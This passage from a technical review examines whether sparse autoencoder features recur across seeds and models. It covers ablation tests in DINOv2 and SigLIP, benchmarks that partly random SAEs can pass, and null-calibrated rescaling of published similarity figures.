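Two features can point in the same direction and still have different effects, because what a feature adds at each token depends on its activation as well as its decoder vector. Decoder cosine compares only the vectors and activation correlation only the activations, so a match on one is little evidence of a match on the other. Neither measures the feature's effect on the model's output. In the two one-layer transformers, for example, a pair of features with an activation correlation of 0.98 had negatively correlated effects on the scores of possible next tokens.

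The same problem arises with two SAEs on one model. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, a feature for medical words, especially those about cancer, has a match that responds to mathematical expressions and code. The encoder and decoder matchings both paired these features, with an alignment of 0.4 to 0.6, several times the chance level. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) reports that even features recovered at a cosine of almost 1 can be causally inert, meaning that intervening on them has no effect. The inert share was 9% in an excellent SAE and up to 77% in a degraded one.

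### Removing a feature and its match

In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, published in November 2026, Karl Li compares matched features by what happens when each is removed. An ablation subtracts everything a feature adds to the tokens of one layer, then runs the later layers on what remains. Karl Li ablates a feature from one SAE, separately ablates its match from an SAE trained with another seed, and compares the two changes in the model's output:

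output error = Σ‖second change − first change‖² / Σ‖first change‖²

The sums cover every output token of several hundred images. A pair passes the output test if its error is at most 0.25, which means the difference between the two changes is at most half the size of the first change.

The models are vision encoders, which divide an image into patches and represent each patch as a vector, called a token. They are the base version of Meta's DINOv2 and the image encoder of Google's SigLIP, and each has 12 layers. In each of three settings, Karl Li trained five SAEs from different seeds, matched their features one-to-one by the cosine similarity of their decoder vectors, and sampled 128 features from each SAE. Pairing each sampled feature with its match in each of the other four SAEs gives 2,560 pairs per setting.

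As a control, Karl Li took 512 matched pairs in each setting and swapped partners among them three times, producing 1,536 permuted pairs. The last two columns show the results on 500 images not used to train the SAEs.

| Setting | Features per SAE | All matched pairs that pass, of 2,560 | Matched pairs in the control that pass, of 512 | Permuted pairs that pass, of 1,536 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 layer 6 | 6,144 | 304 (12%) | 54 | 0 |
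| SigLIP layer 11 | 6,144 | 1,057 (41%) | 230 | 0 |
| DINOv2 layer 11, half width | 3,072 | 1,790 (70%) | 356 | 0 |

None of the 4,608 permuted pairs passes, so chance pairing explains almost none of the successes. But this control is easy to beat. The output error is about 2 if a feature's partner has an unrelated effect of the same size and 1 if the partner has no effect, both far above 0.25. The control also gives each feature an arbitrary partner instead of the best of thousands.

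Two other controls do repeat the search. Karl Li matched features into SAEs with frozen random decoder vectors, and none of the 3,200 pairs passed in any setting. With 6,144 random directions in 768 dimensions, the best match expected by chance has a cosine of only about 0.15, so this result was almost guaranteed. The second control is more demanding and uses SAEs trained on random data with the same covariance as the real activations. One of 2,560 pairs passed at DINOv2 layer 11, and none passed at SigLIP layer 11. Karl Li did not train such SAEs for DINOv2 layer 6.

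The pass rates therefore need almost no correction for chance, but they do depend on the SAEs. In a preliminary setting that Karl Li used to design the test, SAEs with 6,144 features on DINOv2 layer 11 had a pass rate of 41%, compared with 70% for SAEs half that size on the same layer. Each SAE was trained on only about a million distinct tokens, repeated many times. Since features become more reproducible with more data, larger training sets might raise the rates. The study didn't test any language models. It also didn't include an untrained encoder, so it doesn't show how much of the agreement depends on what the encoder learned.

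### Strong matches that fail

Karl Li calls a match strong if its encoder and decoder cosine similarities are both above 0.7, and weak otherwise. His criterion for a strong match is close to Paulo and Belrose's definition of a shared feature.

| Setting | Strong matches | Strong matches that pass | Strong matches that fail | Weak matches | Weak matches that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 layer 6 | 512 | 304 | 208 | 2,048 | 0 |
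| SigLIP layer 11 | 1,338 | 1,057 | 281 | 1,222 | 0 |
| DINOv2 layer 11, half width | 2,016 | 1,790 | 226 | 544 | 0 |

The 512 strong matches at DINOv2 layer 6 are a separate set from the 512 pairs in the permuted control. About 41% of these matches fail the output test, compared with 21% at SigLIP layer 11 and 11% at DINOv2 layer 11. In these settings, a strong match in direction is necessary but not sufficient for passing the test.

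A formula from the study shows why. Measured at the edited layer instead of the output, the error between two features is

layer error = 1 + r² − 2rcρ

where c is the decoder cosine, ρ is the cosine between the two features' activation lists, and r is the size of the second list divided by the size of the first. For given values of c and ρ, the smallest possible error is 1 − (cρ)². It can be 0.25 or less only if cρ is at least 0.87.

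A pair with a decoder cosine of 0.7 therefore has a layer error of at least 0.51, even if the two features are active on the same tokens. If the directions are identical but the activation cosine is 0.72, the error is at least 0.48. Karl Li tested this second kind of failure by copying each SAE and exchanging the encoder weights among its features while keeping every decoder vector. All the decoder cosines were exactly 1, but none of the 640 pairs passed.

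Matched features usually fail because they add different vectors to the edited layer, not because later layers magnify a small difference. Predicting that a pair passes whenever its layer error is at most 0.25 is wrong for only 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting. Karl Li added this rule and the permuted control after seeing the main results, but the rule remained accurate on new images and on a second sample of features. In at least one exception, a pair at DINOv2 layer 11 had a layer error of 0.178 but an output error of 0.451 on a further set of new images.

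One feature might also correspond to several features in the other SAE, so Karl Li fitted a weighted sum of what all the second SAE's features add to the layer. This raised the number of passing pairs only slightly, from 304 to 345 at layer 6 of DINOv2 and from 1,790 to 1,852 at layer 11. In any setting, at most 11 weak matches went from failing to passing. Splitting a feature into several therefore explains few of the failures.

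*Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* reports that functional agreement lagged behind decoder similarity, so ablation tests may be especially important for SAEs with limited training.

### Features that recur across seeds matter more

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* tests how much a model's predictions depend on features that recur across seeds. In the paper's 96 GPT-2 SAEs, about half of all features are stable and a tenth are unstable. The researchers removed random sets of features from an SAE's reconstruction and measured how much explained variance fell. They then put the reduced reconstruction back into GPT-2 and measured the change in next-token prediction error.

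Stable features are active on 0.44% of tokens on average, and unstable ones on 0.18%. To compensate, the researchers removed four unstable features for every stable one and repeated each comparison with ten random draws. Removing the unstable features changed explained variance only slightly and raised prediction error modestly. Removing a quarter as many stable features worsened both much more. The researchers plotted these effects but did not give their sizes in the text.

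The four-to-one ratio more than offsets the difference in frequency, since at the average rates the unstable set has about 1.6 times as many activations as the stable set. But the control doesn't match how strongly features activate, and stable features have more of the very high average activations, so some of their greater effect could come from strength alone. The researchers also tested a version that rescaled each reduced reconstruction to its original length. This compensates for the lost length, but not for the difference in strength between individual features.

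Stable features also carry most of the signal partly because more of them are active on each token. The shares and average frequencies imply that about 38 of the 64 features active on each token are stable and about 3 are unstable.

Another experiment gave a similar result by building new dictionaries instead of removing features from a finished SAE. The researchers pooled features from many SAEs, removed near-duplicates and built each dictionary from either the most or the least reproducible features. After brief training on about 2 million tokens, the dictionaries built from the most reproducible features explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE. Those built from the least reproducible features did worse than an SAE that started from random weights and had the same training.

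Automatically generated descriptions suggest that unstable features, those that fail to recur, tend to respond to fragments of words, while stable features respond more often to phrases and grammatical roles. The word "substring" appears in 38.9% of the descriptions of unstable features and 11.3% of those of stable features. The word "phrase" appears in 4.1% of the descriptions of unstable features and 32.0% of those of stable features.

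These experiments show that recurring features matter more within one SAE, but they don't compare the effect of removing a stable feature with the effect of removing its counterpart in another SAE. The vision study makes that comparison, and it found a related pattern at DINOv2 layer 6. In all five SAEs at that layer, the features whose ablations carried over to all four other SAEs explained more variance than any of 200 random sets of the same size. At layer 11, this was true of only one of the five SAEs.

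### Good benchmark scores from partly random SAEs

Researchers often judge SAEs by benchmarks instead of comparing features across seeds. Korznikov and colleagues tested whether good scores show that an SAE has recovered a model's real features. They first used artificial data containing 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 features active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, four SAE designs all explained about 71% of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true features, almost all among the most common, while the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%.

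Real language models have no known list of features, so the researchers compared fully trained SAEs with partly random versions. The table shows results for BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, averaged over three seeds. Probing measures how accurately a single feature identifies a concept such as sentiment, where guessing would score 0.50. Editing measures whether changing features can alter one fact about a subject, such as the country a city is in, without altering others.

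| SAE | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Decoder frozen at random values | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Decoder kept near its random start | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Encoder frozen at random values | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

In the paper's headline comparison, the best random variant for each test scores 0.69 against the trained SAE's 0.72 for probing, 0.73 against 0.72 for editing and 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability. No single random variant in the table matches the trained SAE on all three tests. The frozen decoder comes close on probing but falls well behind on editing, while the decoder kept near its starting values does the reverse.

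Freezing only the decoder still lets the encoder learn when each feature should be active. Probing and interpretability scores depend on those activations, not on the decoder vectors, so they can be high even if every decoder vector is arbitrary.

An SAE whose decoder vectors must stay near their random starting directions can still learn partial versions of real features. At the minimum allowed cosine of 0.8 with its starting direction, a vector can have a cosine of 0.6 with any chosen direction perpendicular to that start, while the best chance cosine for a dictionary of this size is about 0.1. Raising the minimum to 0.95 lowered the editing score from 0.728 to 0.681, and freezing the same kind of random vectors completely lowered it to 0.562. Editing therefore benefits from learned directions in this layer.

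Elsewhere, the editing test barely distinguishes good SAEs from useless ones. The score averages success at changing the target fact and success at preserving the others, so an edit that does nothing scores about 0.5. On layer 16 of Llama 3 8B, an SAE with a frozen decoder explained none of the variance and did no better than chance on the probing test. It still scored 0.485 on editing, compared with 0.527 for the fully trained version.

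Korznikov and colleagues compared trained BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs with random variants on two layers of Gemma-2-2B and one layer of Llama 3 8B. The trained SAEs scored significantly higher in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. Each SAE had only three seeds, so the lack of a significant difference in the other comparisons doesn't establish that the scores are equal. The results show that a random variant can achieve most of a good score, but they don't show that training adds nothing. The researchers describe their work as a criticism of evaluation methods rather than a rejection of SAEs.

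SAEs can also score similarly without sharing many features. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, BatchTopK SAEs trained on 5 million tokens came close to the reference trained on 500 million tokens in reconstruction and probing, although only 2.2% of their features counted as shared.

These near-ties may be partly due to the benchmarks. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin audited SAEBench, the standard collection of SAE tests, and recommended dropping two of its measures, both based on the effect of removing features. The other measures were also noisy when repeated on the same SAE and poor at distinguishing better SAEs from worse ones. A tie on such a test is weak evidence that two SAEs are equally good, and even weaker evidence that they contain the same features.

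## The reported figures on one corrected scale

The studies report correlations, cosines and percentages, and compare them with different baselines or with none. Gröger and colleagues propose a scale on which 0 means no better than chance and 1 means a perfect match. They designed it for comparing whole layers, but the same arithmetic works for single units given a suitable null.

### The calibrated score

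Let s be the reported similarity and t the null's critical value, which chance alone exceeds only 5% of the time. For a measure whose maximum is 1, the calibrated score is zero if s is at or below t. Otherwise it is

(s − t) / (1 − t)

A correlation of 0.60 with a critical value of 0.20 therefore becomes 0.50. For an average over many units, the score is the share of units that would need to match perfectly to give an average of s if all the others matched only at level t.

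The calibrated score divides by 1 − t, whereas the excess correlation used for GPT-2 neurons is just the best match minus the baseline. A neuron with a best match of 0.95 and a baseline of 0.50 has an excess of 0.45, which misses the 0.5 cut-off, but a calibrated score of 0.90. The calibrated score also differs from Liu's multiples of chance, which ranked the SAEs on Pythia-410M above the more similar ones on a small transformer. Calibrated scores would instead be about 0.4 for Pythia-410M and 0.6 for the small transformer, in the same order as the raw similarities.

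To find t, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the inputs repeatedly and rank the real score among the shuffled ones. At the 5% level this takes at least 19 shuffles, because with fewer the critical value is the highest score and the result is always zero. They recommend at least 200. The 16 random SAEs in the Pythia–Mamba study and the ten random pairings for the two Gemma-2 models would both fall below the minimum of 19.

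Some studies report only the average of the null distribution. Gröger and colleagues tested a version of the formula that uses this average instead of t, and it also brought scores for unrelated data down to about zero. But roughly half of chance results exceed the average, so a positive score on this version is not evidence of a real match.

### Repeating every selection step

Gröger and colleagues require researchers to repeat the whole analysis, including any selection, when they compute the null. For example, a researcher might compare a 12-layer model with a 24-layer model and report the highest similarity among the 288 pairs of layers. For each shuffle of the inputs, the researcher must then apply the same shuffle to every layer, compute all 288 similarities, and keep the highest.

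Correcting each pair of layers separately does not account for then picking the highest score. Each pair has a 5% chance of exceeding its own critical value, so about 14 of the 288 pairs would do so even if the models were unrelated. In simulations with unrelated layers, scores corrected this way still rose with the number of layers. For matched units, the chance calculation should repeat the search for a partner, the choice of layer, any filters and the final averaging.

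A shuffled null doesn't account for the effect of shared text, even when every step is repeated. Gröger and colleagues fed the same inputs to two unrelated random networks, and the calibrated score stayed at zero, but those inputs were independent random vectors, which lack the repeated words of real text.

### Do models converge as they grow?

Gröger and colleagues used their method to re-examine the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. According to this hypothesis, models represent the world more similarly as they become more capable, even if one processes images and the other text. The test compared 12 language models with 17 vision models on 1,024 images and their matching texts, using the highest similarity over all pairs of layers.

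Centred kernel alignment (CKA) is a global measure that compares the similarities among all the inputs in one model with those in the other. CKA can be high by chance when layers are wide and inputs are few, and in simulations it approached 0.8 for unrelated data. Larger models tend to have wider layers and more of them, and both raise their raw scores.

Calibration reduced the correlation between CKA and the language models' capability from 0.86 to 0.45. For the Procrustes score, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39. The trend in these global measures therefore largely disappeared, although a weak one may remain.

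Calibration barely changed the correlation with capability for a local measure, which went from 0.85 to 0.84. This measure counts how many of each input's ten nearest neighbours are the same in both models, so its chance level is only 10 in 1,023, or about 1%, however wide the layers are. Calibration removed most of the global trend, but all 204 pairs of models remained significantly similar on both kinds of measure.

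*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, released in September 2026, disputes the conclusion that only local structure converges. The global measures depend on distances, while the neighbour measure depends only on which inputs are close, so the comparison varied both the scale and the use of distances. The researchers built a global measure that ignores distances. They found the shortest set of links connecting all 1,024 inputs in each model, then counted the links each pair of models shared. After the same calibration, this measure also generally rose with capability. Its rank correlation with the neighbour measure was 0.968 across the 204 pairs.

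They then gave less weight to shared links whose lengths differed between the models. At a setting where a 10% difference cuts a link's weight to about 0.39, the neighbour measure kept 39% of its calibrated score and the global measure kept 35%. Stricter weighting lowers any score, but it also flattened the trend with capability for both measures. The models seem to agree increasingly on which inputs are related, but much less on how far apart those inputs are.

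The new measure is more local than it sounds. The shortest set of links always includes each input's link to its nearest neighbour, and at most two inputs can share such a link. At least half of the links therefore join nearest neighbours, which partly explains the correlation of 0.968.

### Rescaling the Pythia–Mamba results

The rescaled figures from here on do not appear in the original papers. They come from applying the formula to published values. For the random SAE, Wang and colleagues give a critical value of 0.196 at the stricter 1% level, so the match between Pythia and Mamba features becomes

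(0.681 − 0.196) / (1 − 0.196) ≈ 0.60

After correction, the skyline for a second Pythia model falls from 0.725 to 0.66, and the skyline for a second SAE on the same Pythia falls from 0.806 to 0.76. Using the same null for all three scores keeps their order but widens the gaps between them by about a quarter. Mamba's score drops from 84% to 80% of the higher skyline.

This null is only approximate for the skylines, because Wang and colleagues matched the random SAE to Mamba's SAEs. The second Pythia has half as many layers to search, which would lower the null to about 0.19 but leave both rescaled skylines the same to two decimal places. If the random search covered only one layer's worth of features, the null for Mamba should be about 0.22, and Mamba's score would be 0.59.

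On the corrected scale, the neuron score of 0.291 becomes about 0.23. This is only a rough estimate, because the published null of 0.078 is an average, not a critical value. The only baseline in the 2024 preprint by Wang and colleagues is neurons, which are a poor null for features. Treating the neuron score of 0.291 as chance would reduce the feature score to 0.55, which is too low if some of the neuron matches are real.

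The rise from 0.681 to 0.792 in models with 2.8 billion parameters must be compared with its own null, for the same reason CKA did. The calibrated score would stay at 0.60 only if the null rose from 0.196 to about 0.48.

### Where the formula misleads

The formula barely changes the highest score in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*. The SVCCA for the two Gemma-2 models is 0.70 and the null is 0.009, so the calibrated score is still 0.70. The small correction doesn't make this the best-supported figure, because the null shuffles pairs that have already passed the search and the filters, and a null should repeat those selection steps. If a null that repeated them reached 0.30, the calibrated score would be 0.57. If it reached 0.50, the score would be 0.40.

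Nor can any rescaling account for the roughly four-fifths of feature pairs that Lan and colleagues typically dropped.

With few pairs, it matters whether the null value is an average or a critical value. The 21 pairs of country features in the Gemma models scored 0.39, compared with an average of 0.17 after shuffling. Using the average gives a calibrated score of 0.27. But the p-value was 0.07, so more than 5% of shuffles scored at least 0.39, and the proper calibrated score, which uses the critical value, is zero.

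Average decoder cosines are easier to rescale, using the highest cosine expected by chance for random directions. Song and colleagues' score of 0.80 for TopK SAEs becomes about 0.76, and the highest average that Jedryszek and Crook found for ordinary TopK SAEs falls from 0.32 to 0.15. The correction reduces low scores more than high ones, so omitting the chance baseline matters most when the reported similarity is modest.

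### Match rates need a false-match rate

Paulo and Belrose report that two SAEs on Pythia-160M share 42% of their features. This is a share of features, so the chance cosine of 0.16 cannot serve as t. Putting it into the formula would give 31%, a meaningless number. The right baseline is the false-match rate f, the share of features without a counterpart that would still pass the test. If every real match passes, then

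corrected share = (observed share − f) / (1 − f)

For random directions, f is practically zero, so the correction leaves the reported 42% unchanged. If near-duplicate decoder vectors raised f to 5%, the corrected share would be 39%.

The choice of cut-off probably matters less here than it does for GPT-2 neurons, because Paulo and Belrose found that matched pairs fall into two groups by cosine similarity, close matches and nearly unrelated pairs. The shared percentage was also essentially the same whether they took each feature's best match or matched features one-to-one.

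Without f, even a match rate as high as Nagaraj and colleagues' 99.98% can be uninformative. If their features are active on about half of all tokens, f could be almost as high as the match rate, and the corrected share could be anything from near zero to near 100%.

### The results side by side

| Study | Units | Headline | Null used | Null value | Corrected figure | What the null leaves unexplained |
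|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Channels in image networks | 83% in conv1 and 8% in conv4 have a match above 0.5 | Not reported | Not reported | Cannot be calculated | Effects of shared images and architecture |
| Bricken and colleagues | SAE features in two one-layer transformers | Median 0.72 | Not reported | Not reported | Cannot be calculated | Effects of pool size, sparsity and shared text |
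| Gurnee and colleagues | Neurons in GPT2-medium | 1.27% with excess above 0.5 | Random mixtures of neurons | Plotted only | Cannot be calculated; headline already subtracts the null | Spiky activations; matches that need no training |
| Wang and colleagues | SAE features in Pythia and Mamba | Mean 0.681 | Random SAE | 0.196 | 0.60 | Single-word features that SAEs find in almost any model |
| Wang and colleagues | Neurons in Pythia and Mamba | Mean 0.291 | Random baseline | 0.078 (average) | About 0.23 | Matches that need no training |
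| Lan and colleagues | Selected SAE feature pairs in two Gemma-2 models | SVCCA 0.70 | Random pairing after selection | 0.009 (average) | 0.70 | Effects of the search and filters; all dropped features |
| Paulo and Belrose | SAE features on the same model | 42% (Pythia), 30% (Llama) | Not reported | Not reported; about 0% for random directions | 42% and 30% against random directions | Clustered decoder vectors |
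| Karl Li | SAE features in vision encoders, compared by ablation | 12%, 41% and 70% pass | Permuted partners; SAEs trained on random data | 0%; at most 0.04% | 12%, 41% and 70% | Matches that an untrained encoder would give |

Zero on the corrected scale means something different for each null. For Pythia and Mamba features, it is the score of arbitrary sparse units run on the same text. For the Gemma-2 models, it is the score of selected features paired at random. Because of this difference, and because SVCCA and activation correlation measure different things, the 0.70 for the Gemma-2 models doesn't show that they are more alike than Pythia and Mamba are.

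For GPT-2 neurons, a corrected score of zero means that the neurons match no better than random mixtures of the same neurons, so even a rotated copy of a layer would score near zero. For Karl Li's ablation tests, zero means that the matches pass no more often than arbitrary partners or, by a stricter baseline, than the best matches in sparse autoencoders trained on random data.

The choice of null can matter more than the rescaling. The Pythia–Mamba score would stay at 0.68 against an idealised token shuffle, which has a chance level of about 0.005, but it is 0.60 against the random SAE. Wang and colleagues did not match SAEs on untrained models, but if such matches scored 0.50, the corrected Pythia–Mamba score would fall to 0.36.

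The same uncertainty is larger for Bricken and colleagues' median of 0.72, which has no null. A chance level of 0.20, similar to the random SAE's, would reduce the median to 0.65. A chance level of 0.53, which would follow if the neuron matches were entirely due to chance, would reduce it to 0.40.
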